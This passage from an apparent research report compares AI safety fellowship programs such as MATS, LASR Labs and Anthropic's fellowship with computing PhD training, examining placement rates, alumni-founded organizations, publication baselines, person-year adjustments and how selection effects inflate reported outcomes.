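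The same table's funding column is more plausible. Among respondents from cohorts 4.0 to 6.1, about 33 of 43 (77%) had received funding since MATS, compared with 16 of 63 (25%) from later cohorts. The earlier cohorts had more time to win grants, and fellows had to find outside funding to join the 2024 extension, so the difference does not necessarily mean that fewer alumni now rely on grants.

### An estimate across nine programs

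Chris Clay, a mathematics student at Bristol, made the broadest estimate, using the 647 LinkedIn profiles he compiled from nine fellowships. He estimated that about 80% of those fellows still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

Clay worked quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment to decide who counted as working in AI safety. He later said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit." The profiles also include people who were still in a program, and counting them as employed in the field would raise the rate.

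The missing alumni are a bigger problem. If the profiles cover half of all alumni, the true rate could be from 40% to 90%. If they cover a third, it could be from 27% to 93%. People who leave AI safety may drop the fellowship from their profile because it no longer helps them, which would make the 80% figure too high. Some senior researchers may drop it too, to avoid messages from strangers, but there are probably fewer of them.

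The match with MATS's 80% is weaker support than it looks, because MATS fellows account for about a third of the profiles and the two estimates therefore partly describe the same people. If MATS's rate is 80%, the other eight programs would also have to average about 80% for the overall rate to reach that figure. Clay agreed that it would be surprising if they all kept as large a share of people in the field as MATS does.

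When a reader asked how many fellows had gone to frontier labs, Clay put the share at 4.5%, or around 30 people, not counting those explicitly on safety teams. This figure may include staff in security, policy and many other roles, so it is not a count of people in capabilities research. It also leaves out anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company.

### Placement rates from other programs

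LASR Labs reports the highest rate, saying that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts have "gone on to work in AI safety ..." That wording would cover someone who took a safety job for six months and then left. LASR doesn't give the number of alumni or the date. It adds that many have continued working with their supervisors or are doing safety research in PhD programs, but doesn't say whether the 90% includes them.

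LASR Labs names employers including the UK AI Security Institute, the EU office that oversees the AI Act, and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, so its definition seems to extend well beyond research. The list also gives little idea of how many alumni work at each employer. In an earlier call for applicants, LASR counted three alumni from one cohort at the UK institute and one on OpenAI's dangerous capabilities evaluations team. The OpenAI team is still on the latest list, possibly because of that one person.

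Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, gives more precise figures. It reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into roles that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety. Because Talos includes both counts, readers can calculate how much the percentage would change if a few doubtful cases were excluded.

Some of the 58 may be in jobs that Talos paid for. After an eight-week reading group and a week in Brussels, Talos matches its top fellows with six-month placements at think tanks, governments and international organizations, which it funds at about €20,000 each. It doesn't say whether the 58 include people in these placements. If ten of them had only such a placement, the rate without them would be 58%. Talos published the figure in an appeal for €200,000 in donations, which gave it a reason to count the placements.

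Anthropic's rate is much lower but measures a narrower outcome. The company reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined it to work full-time on AI safety. It says it has supported "many more" to do such work elsewhere but gives no number. The 35% is therefore a minimum for the share of fellows who went into safety jobs, and Anthropic can count its own hires without a survey. It is the most informative figure any of these programs offers about a specific kind of job, though Anthropic doesn't say which cohorts it covers or how many of those people have stayed.

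Other figures for the same program count job offers instead of hires. In an earlier listing, Anthropic reported that over 40% of fellows received full-time offers, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a range of 25% to 50% across previous cohorts. Some people turn offers down, so a drop from 40% to 35% may only reflect the change in what Anthropic counts. Built In's wide range suggests that a fellow's chances of an offer have varied a lot between cohorts.

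The programs' headline rates are not directly comparable because each program counts different jobs as successes. LASR has the highest rate and Anthropic the lowest, but LASR's would include a fellow who joined a grantmaker, while Anthropic's would exclude a fellow who joined the UK AI Security Institute.

### Organizations founded by alumni

According to MATS, 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded an AI safety startup that is still active. MATS's examples include Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs.

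The 10% figure is based on the number of founders, not organizations, so three alumni who start one company together add three people to the total. New organizations can also raise the ordinary placement rate by hiring alumni. MATS, LASR and ERA all list Apollo Research among the employers that have hired their alumni. One successful founder may therefore account for several placements, including some for alumni of other programs.

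Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, is also hard to credit to one training route. He had started a PhD in machine learning and was doing some safety research on a grant when he paused the degree and joined MATS in early 2023. There he decided that the biggest risk was deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and that nobody was building tests for it. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he says that MATS gave him time to develop the research plan and find the founding team. The post, written by an employee of Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, acknowledges that its success stories were handpicked. If everyone who ever started a PhD is counted as PhD-trained, Apollo belongs to the record of both routes.

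Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training, also grew out of MATS. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, became interested in the subject as a fellow and helped organize two conferences on it, which led to Timaeus's research agenda. Respondents to the 2024 survey reported founding Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval, and one of the 18 fellows in the follow-up to the 2024 extension had co-founded Decode Research.

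Founders also move on. One of PRISM Eval's co-founders is now starting another company, WeaveMind. Both companies would be included in a count of organizations founded, but this person would be included only once in a count of founders. Whether the person still counts as working in AI safety depends on what WeaveMind does.

The founding rate may soon become harder to interpret. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founding organizations and building the field, aimed partly at people who are already launching something. More alumni will probably be founders as a result, but some will already have been founders when they applied.

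## Finding a doctoral baseline and putting both records on one scale

A placement rate of 75% or a publication rate of 69% is hard to interpret without comparable figures for people trained another way. Good national data exist on the first jobs of computing PhD graduates and on how long the degree takes. Data on how much they publish are much more limited, and hardly anyone seems to have tracked doctoral students in AI safety as a group.

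### First jobs of computing PhD graduates

Two American surveys cover first jobs. The Computing Research Association (CRA) runs the Taulbee Survey, in which university departments report on their own students. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) runs the Survey of Earned Doctorates, an annual census of people who complete a research doctorate in the United States. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) reports that over 90% of new doctorate recipients answer the NCSES survey, while an average of 73% of US institutions answer CRA's.

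The NCSES column below comes from *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*. NCSES reports sectors only for graduates with a definite job, so the table converts those figures to shares of everyone who reported their plans. It also counts every postdoc (a temporary research post after the PhD) as academic.

| First destination | CRA, 2025 (1,515 known) | NCSES, 2024 (2,256 reported) |
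|---|---|---|
| Industry | 61.7% | 35.6% |
| Academia, including postdocs | 32.2% | 36.7% |
| Government | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Nonprofit | No separate category | 1.8% |
| Unemployed or still looking | 0.7% | 22.0% |
| Other | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Timing probably explains most of the difference in the "still looking" row. Graduates answer the NCSES survey around the time they finish, when many don't have a job yet. Departments answer CRA's survey later, and if a department has lost touch with a graduate, that person's job is recorded as unknown. CRA's percentages leave out 578 such people, or 28% of the 2,093 graduates.

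Industry's share would be 45% if none of the 578 went into industry and 72% if all of them did. Academia could overtake industry only if at least 448 of the 578 (78%) had gone into academia, so CRA's ranking of the two is fairly safe, though the exact shares are uncertain.

The choice of denominator matters here as much as it does for the short programs. In the NCSES data, 63.0% of graduates with a definite job go into industry, close to CRA's 61.7%. The share is 36% among all graduates who reported their plans, a group that also includes postdocs and people still looking for work.

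Shares can also change a lot in a year. In 63 departments that have reported to CRA every year since 2020, industry's share rose from 54.8% in 2024 to 61.4% in 2025, while academia's fell from 40.1% to 33.1%. Comparing 2025 fellows with 2024 graduates could make a change of that size look like a difference between the routes.

For AI specifically, the best figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In 2024, 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into academia, government or industry chose industry, down from 77% in 2022. The share fell mainly because the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145, while the number taking industry jobs barely changed, from 280 to 288. These figures also come from the Taulbee Survey, so they don't independently confirm CRA's.

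Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, matched about 150,000 people who had written computer science conference papers to their online professional profiles. Of these people, 56% reported a PhD. Three years after finishing a PhD, 53% of 2020 graduates were in industry, compared with 39% of 2005 graduates. Between the same two groups, the share on the tenure track, the path to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%, and the share at six large technology companies rose from 5% to 11%.

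Everyone in that dataset had published at least one paper, so it leaves out PhD graduates who never published at a major computer science conference. The six companies are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so a researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI counts as working elsewhere in industry.

### Why these job figures can't be set beside placement rates

The doctoral surveys record the sector a graduate works in, while the short programs mostly report whether alumni work on AI safety. In CRA's Taulbee Survey, a job on Google DeepMind's safety team and a job improving ad targeting at the same company both count toward industry's share. Only the first would count toward MATS's placement rate. The gap between CRA's 62% and MATS's 75% therefore doesn't measure how the two routes differ.

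A fair comparison would need both facts about each person and a group of PhD graduates who wanted to work in AI safety, since most computing students never intended to. If 3% of all computing PhDs ended up in the field, that could mean either that the doctorate is a poor route into it or that few students tried.

The sector data do suggest that the groups end up at different types of employers. Only 3.1% of computing PhDs with definite jobs in 2024, around 40 people, were joining nonprofits. In Chris Clay's rough count of LinkedIn profiles, most fellowship alumni who were still in AI safety worked at nonprofits. The difference probably reflects how many AI safety organizations are nonprofits, since a PhD graduate entering AI safety would find many of the same employers.

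### How long the degree takes

According to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, people who earned computing doctorates in 2024 finished a median of 5.7 years after starting the doctoral program and 7.0 years after starting graduate school. The two figures differ because 73% had earned a master's degree, often elsewhere. The median age at graduation was 30.8.

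The number of papers per year depends on which of these starting points is used. Five papers is 0.88 a year over 5.7 years, or 0.71 a year over 7.0 years. Both durations are medians that include only people who finished.

### How much doctoral students publish

No survey appears to report how many papers a typical machine learning PhD graduate has written, so any baseline has to combine data from other groups.

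*On the shoulders of students?* (2011) summarizes a 1996 survey of more than 9,000 US doctoral students, in which about 66% of engineering students and 52% of science and mathematics students had some research output. Counting only journal articles lowered these shares to 47% and 44%. The respondents were still studying, so many would have published later, and the survey predates machine learning's shift to large conferences. It is now mainly useful for showing that a stricter definition of a publication can cut a doctoral publication rate by 19 points, much as it does for fellows.

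*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu et al., 2026), a more recent source, counts computer science papers on arXiv, the field's main preprint server. It uses *fractional credit*, which divides each paper equally among its authors, so each author of a four-author paper gets a quarter of a paper. In 2025, authors who had first posted a computer science paper on arXiv after 2021 averaged 0.33 papers' worth of credit, while those who had posted in both 2021 and 2025 averaged 0.99.

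A doctoral student probably starts near the lower rate and may approach the higher one. Over 5.7 years, the lower rate would yield 1.9 papers' worth of credit and the higher rate 5.6. That range is probably too high for many students, because the averages include only people who posted a paper in 2025, and most students have years without one.

The lower rate does allow a rough check on one short program. At LASR Labs, teams of three or four write a paper in 13 weeks, so each fellow gets credit for a quarter to a third of a paper, about as much as the average newcomer got in a year. That is good output for the time, but many of the newcomers were probably not doing research full-time. Counting the supervisor as an author would also reduce each fellow's credit to between a fifth and a quarter of a paper.

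### Doctoral students funded to work on AI safety

Two fellowships have selected PhD students partly for their interest in AI safety. These students would be a better comparison group than general computing graduates, who are a poor match for people who chose the field.

Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship supported machine learning students who wanted the long-term effects of AI to be central to their research. Its classes had seven members in 2018 (Good Ventures, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*), eight in 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*), ten in 2020 (Good Ventures, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*), five in 2021, and eleven in 2022 (Good Ventures, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*). Good Ventures counted more than 397 applicants for the 2021 class.

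The awards for these 41 people came to about $8.9 million, or $217,000 each over five years. A 12-week place at MATS can cost about $60,000 in stipend and compute alone. The same money funds more time in a doctorate, partly because students live on less and partly because universities often cover costs that a short program has to pay itself.

The other group holds the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 15 recipients from the classes of 2022 to 2025. The fellowship pays tuition and fees for five years and, in the US, UK and Canada, $40,000 a year for living expenses. The institute is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the program.

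Neither funder appears to have published a report on how much its fellows wrote or where they went to work. The Future of Life Institute's list gives a current job for only one of the 15, Zhijing Jin, who is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. It still lists Johannes Treutlein, the MATS alumnus, at UC Berkeley, although he is now at Anthropic.

The institute also lists 15 papers under the heading "Results," but a publication rate can't be reliably calculated from them. Eleven come from a single group, the Jinesis AI Lab, and the other four have only four fellows among their authors. The remaining fellows may have published just as much without anyone adding their papers to the page.

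New Buterin fellows must agree to donate half their gross pay to charity if, within two years of the fellowship, they join a company that is racing to build highly capable AI and doesn't push for strong binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Even if a complete list of jobs showed a low share of Buterin fellows at these companies, that would be weak evidence about whether a PhD helps people get such jobs, because the pledge discourages fellows from taking them and probably discourages people who want them from applying for the fellowship.

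It is also unclear when to start counting. Open Philanthropy described Adam Gleave, a member of its 2022 fellowship class, as a fifth-year PhD candidate. Most of what Gleave had published by the end of the doctorate probably predated the fellowship, so it belongs to the doctoral route's record but not the fellowship's.

The two lists contain 56 names, so one person could look up everyone's papers and jobs in a few days. Adding doctoral students from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research group at UC Berkeley, would enlarge the group, though some people may appear on more than one list. The group would still be small and unusually strong, so comparing it with all MATS alumni would partly measure how hard each award was to win.

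### Adjusting for time and shared authorship

In a hypothetical example, a PhD graduate has five papers after five years, each written with one supervisor, and a fellow has one paper with four authors after nine months of full-time research.

To compare people who trained for different lengths of time, researchers can divide output by *person-years*, where one person-year is a year of full-time research by one person. The fellow's nine months are 0.75 person-years. Fractional credit then adjusts for team size.

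| Measure | Graduate | Fellow | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 1 | Graduate |
| Papers per person-year | 1.00 | 1.33 | Fellow |
| Fractional credit | 2.50 | 0.25 | Graduate |
| Fractional credit per person-year | 0.50 | 0.33 | Graduate |

The last row depends on how many authors the graduate's papers had. If each of the five papers had three authors, the graduate's rate would be 0.33, the same as the fellow's. With four authors each, it would be 0.25, below the fellow's. Computer science papers on arXiv averaged 4.75 authors in 2023–25, according to Li and colleagues, so assuming two authors favors the graduate.

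The right measure depends on the purpose. An employer who wants someone with a long record of finished projects has good reason to look at the total, while a rate should matter more to someone deciding how to spend the next year. Even then, using the fellow's rate means assuming that the fellow could keep finishing a paper every nine months, and a single paper is weak evidence of that.

Rates become unreliable over very short periods. If a full-time year is 1,920 hours, a SPAR fellow who works 65 hours has done about 0.03 person-years of research. A quarter share of one paper would give that fellow an absurd rate of more than seven papers a year. The fix is to divide the whole group's total credit by its total person-years. If ten such fellows earned one quarter share between them, the group's rate would be 0.74 papers per person-year, which is still high but includes the nine who published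 nothing.

For part-time programs, person-years also need to be calculated from hours worked rather than calendar time. Counting three months at SPAR as a quarter of a person-year would make that 65-hour fellow look about one-seventh as productive.

### Allowing for the mentor and for earlier research

Splitting credit for a paper equally among its authors assumes they contributed equally, which is rarely true. A mentor may supply the question and method and largely decide which results to trust, while the fellow runs most of the experiments. Some mentors do little beyond reading drafts. Doctoral supervisors vary just as much, although a student close to finishing usually has to show more independence.

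One alternative is to weight authors by their place in the author list. In their study of biomedical students, Mather, Rowell and colleagues divided each paper's score by the square of the author's position, so a fourth author gets a sixteenth of a first author's credit. They also included the journal's impact factor. Without it, the invented fellow would score 1.33 papers a year as first author and 0.08 as fourth author. In machine learning, the supervisor often comes last and several people may share first place, so researchers would have to read each paper's contribution notes before applying such a rule.

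An experienced co-author may also help people keep publishing. Li and colleagues found that people whose first computer science paper had an established co-author were 19 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years than people who started on a team of newcomers. The figures imply that about 71% of the first group and 52% of the second published again. Established researchers tend to choose promising newcomers, though, so we can't attribute the whole difference to their help.

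Time spent on earlier research should count too, because many fellows arrive with some doctoral training. If the invented fellow had spent two years in a doctorate before the program, the paper would follow 2.75 years of research and the rate would drop from 1.33 papers a year to 0.36. Any papers from those two years should also count. The same rule applies to a PhD graduate who spent two years as a research assistant before enrolling.

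The longer period is better for measuring how productive people are relative to their experience, and the shorter one for describing what happened during the program. But using the shorter period means crediting the program with skills people already had.

### Comparing the same years, venues and employers

Machine learning conferences have grown so quickly that a 2018 publication record is hard to compare with one from 2025. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that ICLR had 198 papers in 2017 and roughly nineteen times as many in 2025. ICML's annual output grew nearly eightfold over the same period. Submissions have grown too, so these conferences aren't necessarily easier to get into, but far more people now have a main-conference paper.

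Individual authors also appear on more papers. Li and colleagues found that the average active computer science author was on 1.54 arXiv papers a year in 2010–12 and 2.36 in 2023–25. Someone with two papers a year would have been 30% above average in the earlier period but 15% below it in the later one. The average number of authors per paper also rose, from 2.64 to 4.75. Dividing papers per author by authors per paper gives the average fractional credit, which fell from 0.58 to 0.50.

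Because short programs in AI safety have grown recently, a study that uses all available alumni will compare mostly recent fellows with PhD graduates from a wider span of years. Raw paper counts would then favor the fellows, and fractional credit would slightly favor the graduates. A better study would match each fellow with a PhD graduate who was publishing in the same years, and would compare workshop papers with workshop papers.

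Averages can still mislead after matching. Li and colleagues followed authors who had been in the top 5% for first-author papers in 2018–20. Among those who published first-author papers in both 2021 and 2025, the average rose by about a third, but the median stayed at two a year. A few very productive people can raise either group's average even if the typical member's output doesn't change.

Where people work after training affects their output too. Miserocchi and colleagues found that five years after a move, researchers who had joined one of the six large technology companies were publishing about 57% less than those who had taken tenure-track jobs, and about 46% less when counting only AI papers. The output of those who joined the companies had been rising quickly before they moved, so some of the decline may be a return to a normal pace.

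If one route sends more people to companies that publish little, its alumni will appear less productive after training even if they are equally able. The 57% may not apply to safety teams at Anthropic or OpenAI, since neither was among the six companies in the study. But a study of later output should at least compare alumni who work for the same kind of employer.

### Counting people who leave

Surveys of PhD graduates leave out everyone who started a doctorate and quit. Prospective students who choose a doctorate might also quit, so a comparison meant for them has to include people who did.

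Suppose 100 people start a PhD. Seventy finish after five years with five papers each, and the other 30 leave after two years with an average of half a paper. The graduates average five papers, but all 100 average 3.65. The drop in papers per person-year is smaller, from 1.00 to 0.89, because the people who left also spent less time in the program.

The assumption that people who leave have published less is reasonable, because the 1996 survey described in *On the shoulders of students?* found a positive link between publishing and completing the degree. This could be because students who are doing well both publish and stay, or because having a paper makes it easier to finish.

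Measuring a completion rate requires following the same students over time. Annual totals can't provide one, because students who finish in the same year started in several different years. The 63 departments with continuous CRA data awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025. Dividing that by their 2021 intake of 1,714 suggests a completion rate of 79%, but dividing it by their 2020 intake of about 1,230 gives an impossible 110%.

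Short-program figures should likewise cover everyone who started. In the MATS tracker, 75% of fellows who stayed for an extension had published, compared with 69% of all fellows in the same rounds. Reporting only the 75% would be like surveying only PhD graduates. The count should also include people who left a program early, along with the weeks they worked.

Some people leave one route for the other. A student who quits a PhD after two years to join a short program shouldn't count only as a doctoral dropout or only as a successful fellow. A study could assign the two years to the doctorate and the following months to the program, then report people who took both routes as a separate group.

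### A parallel from medical training

In a well-documented case from biomedical research, one group seems to need much less time for the same output. *Dispelling the myth* (Mather, Rowell and colleagues, 2024) compared 57 MD-PhD graduates, who combined a medical degree with a PhD, with 361 people who earned only a PhD. All graduated from three Harvard Medical School programs between 2011 and 2016.

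| Average per graduate | MD-PhD | PhD only |
|---|---|---|
| Years enrolled in the PhD | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Papers from the PhD | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| First-author papers | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Dividing papers by years enrolled gives 1.09 a year for the MD-PhD graduates and 0.77 for the others, a lead of 41%. But the MD-PhD students had usually completed some coursework and tried out several laboratories during their first two years of medical school, before they enrolled in the PhD. Mather and colleagues concluded that this early work explains why the MD-PhD students' enrollment was 1.5 years shorter after statistical adjustment. Adding those 1.5 years back lowers the MD-PhD rate to 0.82 papers a year and the lead to about 6%.

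That correction is approximate because the researchers didn't measure how many hours the students spent on research in medical school, and coursework is not the same as thesis work. If the early work took only six months of full-time effort, the MD-PhD graduates would still lead by about 27%.

The same problem with start dates arises in AI safety. If a fellow arrives with a half-finished project or two years of doctoral training, measuring output from the first day of the program would credit the program with that earlier work, just as measuring from enrollment does for MD-PhD students.

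The finding of similar output can't show whether a few months in a fellowship produce a researcher as capable as a doctorate does. Both Harvard groups wrote dissertations in the same programs under the same requirements, and even the group with the shorter enrollment took four and a half years. The study also covered only graduates, not people who left, and biology papers take a different amount of work from machine learning papers.

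Mather and colleagues handled publication delays well by collecting papers in January 2021, at least four years after each person graduated, so nearly all the work from the PhD had time to appear. If a study of MATS in December 2026 used the same four-year wait, it could include only alumni who finished by the end of 2022. The first four MATS programs had about 157 of its 631 alumni and ran into 2023, so fewer than 157 would qualify.

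## How selection shapes the results

Even when both groups' output is measured on the same scale, a gap between them may be a selection effect. For both short programs and PhDs, people decide whether to apply, programs choose among the applicants, some of those admitted leave early, and only some of those who stay answer surveys. Each step can raise the average output of the people who remain.

### Who remains at each step

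Many MATS fellows are committed to AI safety before they arrive. In the 2024 alumni survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, at a time when the program paid $4,800 a month. That may exaggerate their earlier commitment, since they answered after the program, knowing what they had gained. Some people can also afford unpaid work more easily than others. But when MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would otherwise have done, 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor, and some of them would probably have published something without the program.

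Returning applicants also fare better in selection. About 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Of these, 15.2% were ranked by at least one mentor as candidates for a place, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS attributes most of this gap to the early stages of selection, but its table suggests that the final stage contributed more. In the empirical track, the largest one, returning applicants were 1.6 times as likely to reach the final stage and 1.8 times as likely to be ranked once there. They may have improved since their last attempt, or perhaps mainly the stronger applicants tried again.

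Applicants also choose among offers. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) describes a PhD program at the University of North Carolina that each year receives about 1,300 applications, interviews about 300 people, admits 220 to 250 (17–19%) and enrolls about 85. If the strongest admitted applicants tend to go elsewhere, the students who enroll will be weaker on average than the admitted group. Of the 280 students who entered between 2008 and 2010, 40 had left or taken only a master's degree by July 2016.

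Alumni surveys then miss many of the people who finish a program. MATS describes its 2025 alumni survey as opt-in and skewed toward engaged and successful alumni, and recommends reading the results as an upper bound.

### What selection alone could produce

For summer 2026, MATS made offers to about 5.5% of its applicants. Suppose it gave each applicant a single score and admitted those with the highest scores. Suppose also that this score has a correlation of 0.5, an assumed value, with the amount of research each person would produce without the program. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that one quantity doesn't rise or fall with the other.

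If scores follow a bell curve, the admitted group averages 2.02 standard deviations above the mean applicant. That number is the height of the curve at the cutoff, 0.111, divided by the share admitted, 0.055. A standard deviation is a unit of spread, and someone one standard deviation above the mean is ahead of about 84% of people. With a correlation of 0.5, half of the lead in scores carries over to output:

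0.5 × 2.02 = 1.01

The admitted group would therefore out-produce the average applicant by about one standard deviation with no training effect at all.

To turn this into publication rates, suppose that 20% of all applicants would publish within two years without the program. The table shows the resulting rates if the program admits the top 5.5% and teaches them nothing.

| Assumed correlation | Admitted group's lead, in standard deviations | Admitted people who publish | Rejected people who publish |
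|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 58% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 77% | 17% |

The figure could rise further if fellows who published are more likely to answer a survey. In the row for 0.5, suppose that 55% of the fellows who published respond and 35% of the others do. The response rate is then 47%, and 68% of respondents have published. MATS's 2024 survey had similar results, with a response rate of 46% and a publication rate of 68%. A publication rate of 68% is therefore consistent with a program that taught nothing. This doesn't show that MATS has no effect, because the example uses invented response rates and a tougher admission rate than MATS probably had in its early years.

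### Why admission rates can mislead

Admitting a smaller share of applicants raises this lead only modestly. With the same assumed correlation, admitting 15% of applicants, as MATS did in winter 2023–24, gives a lead of 0.78 standard deviations, while admitting 24%, as Ohio State's mathematics department did, gives 0.65. Each lead is relative to the program's own applicants, so if the mathematics applicants were 0.4 standard deviations stronger than MATS's, the department would admit the slightly stronger group despite its higher admission rate.

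MATS's data also show that applicants with little chance of getting in can lower the rate considerably. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides 1,683 applicants to the empirical track into five equal groups by application score. Mentors ranked about 22 of the 1,010 people in the bottom three groups (2%) and 125 of the 673 in the top two (19%). If nobody in the bottom three groups had applied, mentors would have ranked 19% of applicants instead of 9%, and they would have ranked nearly the same people.

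A single department's admission rate can make doctoral study look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several departments at once. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo et al., 2025) reports that about 1,800 people apply to MD-PhD programs each year and about 700 (39%) enroll in one. A single program can receive as many as 900 applications for an entering class of about 30.

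### What predicts ratings and publication at MATS

Whether 0.5 is a realistic correlation depends on how well application data predict later performance. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications with the ratings mentors gave fellows during the program. In small samples from three cohorts, application features explained 8% of the variance in ratings for cohort 7.0 (57 fellows), 34% for cohort 8.0 (67 fellows) and 26% for cohort 9.0 (55 fellows).

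These shares are probably too high, because MATS tested each model on the same fellows it had used to build it. A model with many predictors and few fellows partly fits chance patterns in the data. The models appear to use five predictors in the first cohort and nine in the others, and a standard correction for this lowers the shares to about zero, 23% and 12%. The correlations are then roughly 0, 0.5 and 0.3, so the assumed 0.5 is at the top of the range. However, ratings are only a proxy for research output.

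The results also change with the choice of fellows and predictors. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, a model with seven predictors explained 20% of the variance among 86 fellows from cohort 8.0, compared with 34% among the 67 fellows in the main analysis.

No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines one feature, a coding test called CodeSignal. The test predicted admission moderately well, with an AUC of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78 in the three cohorts. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. But among the fellows who got in, test scores had almost no relationship with mentor ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

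MATS also modeled which fellows went on to publish and got AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in four cohorts. At 0.75, the model would give the higher score to the fellow who published in three out of four such pairs. These figures are weak evidence for several reasons:

- MATS again tested the models on the fellows it had used to build them.
- The samples ranged from 87 fellows down to 21, and the 95% confidence intervals, which show the plausible range for each figure, start between 0.54 and 0.59.
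- For the first three cohorts, the samples match the numbers of fellows who did only the main phase, so the models seem to leave out those who stayed for an extension and published more.

In the two cohorts where reviewers scored applicants' publication records, that score was the strongest predictor of later publication. People who had published before MATS were more likely to publish afterward, so part of the alumni's output reflects a habit they already had.

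### How selection can hide what matters

Application scores may still be useful despite the weak correlations inside MATS. MATS had already removed most of the low scorers, and a correlation weakens when it is measured only among people with similar, high scores. This effect is called *range restriction*. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants would fall to 0.21 among the top 5.5%, and the score would explain only 4% of the variance in output instead of 25%.

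In MATS's data, for example, the application score predicted with an AUC of 0.82 whether a mentor would rank an applicant, among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track. Among the 791 who reached the final stage, the AUC was 0.68. Part of the drop is mechanical, since mentors couldn't rank most of the low scorers because they never saw them.

The sample was even more restricted in MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, which used a five-hour engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI gave to selected finalists. Among the 87 who completed it, the correlation between application score and test result was 0.05 (plausible range −0.17 to 0.26). The application score may be useless, or it may be fairly useful but appear weak because the finalists had already been selected.

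Selection can also make two good qualities negatively correlated among the people selected. In the general population, people who are good at the long jump tend to be good at 110-meter races. Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, points out that the two are strongly negatively correlated among Olympic decathletes, because an athlete who is weaker in one event needs to be better in the other to qualify. He calculates that if a program gives equal weight to two unrelated qualities and admits the top half of applicants, the correlation between those qualities among admitted applicants is −0.47. The same calculation gives −0.75 if the program admits the top 5.5%.

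Among MATS fellows, higher coding test scores went with lower mentor ratings for "mission alignment" in all three cohorts, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. One explanation is that applicants with modest coding scores needed unusually strong motivation to be selected.

But range restriction probably doesn't explain the whole CodeSignal result. An AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 means the test had only a moderate influence on admission. Suppose the program admits 12% of applicants, the test makes up a quarter of the variance in the admission score, and the other qualities in the score are unrelated to coding but correlate at 0.4 with ratings. Then a true correlation of about 0.2 between the test and ratings would fall to about zero among fellows, but a true correlation of 0.4 would only fall to about 0.2. MATS had ratings for 198 fellows across the three cohorts, probably enough to detect a correlation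 of 0.2. The test may therefore help sort the whole applicant pool, but it is unlikely to be a strong predictor of how fellows perform.

A program can avoid range restriction by admitting people regardless of their scores. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* describes a fellowship run by Yale's student group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. After two years, the organizers had found no evidence that their interview rankings predicted which fellows stayed engaged. One fall, they admitted everyone they interviewed, which would let them compare high and low scorers.

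### Fellows with and without a doctorate

MATS included education level among the predictors of both ratings and publication. This comes closest to directly comparing fellows with and without a doctorate, but it supports few firm conclusions because MATS shows the size of each predictor's contribution only in charts and doesn't mention education in its written findings. Since no feature was consistently strong, fellows with doctorates are unlikely to have received much higher mentor ratings in all three cohorts.

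The analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference in ratings between fellows with and without doctorates. With 60 fellows, a quarter of them with doctorates, the two groups' averages would have to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. The model also assumes that moving from a master's to a doctorate matters as much as moving from a bachelor's to a master's.

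Even a much larger sample could miss a real difference, because MATS holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose applicants with PhDs are better researchers than other applicants by half a standard deviation on average, and a program measures ability perfectly and admits everyone above one cutoff. If the cutoff admits 5.5% of applicants without a PhD, it admits about 14% of those with one. The PhDs' advantage would show up mostly in these admission rates. Among the admitted fellows, those with PhDs would be better by only 0.08 standard deviations on average, because applicants without a PhD have to be further above their group's average to get in.

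Comparing fellows within the program is therefore a better test of whether MATS gives a doctorate the right weight in admissions than of whether a doctorate makes someone a better researcher. If fellows with PhDs clearly outperformed the others, MATS should probably admit more applicants with PhDs. Comparing admission rates by education would show more about the applicants, but the rates would also reflect how much reviewers favor the credential.

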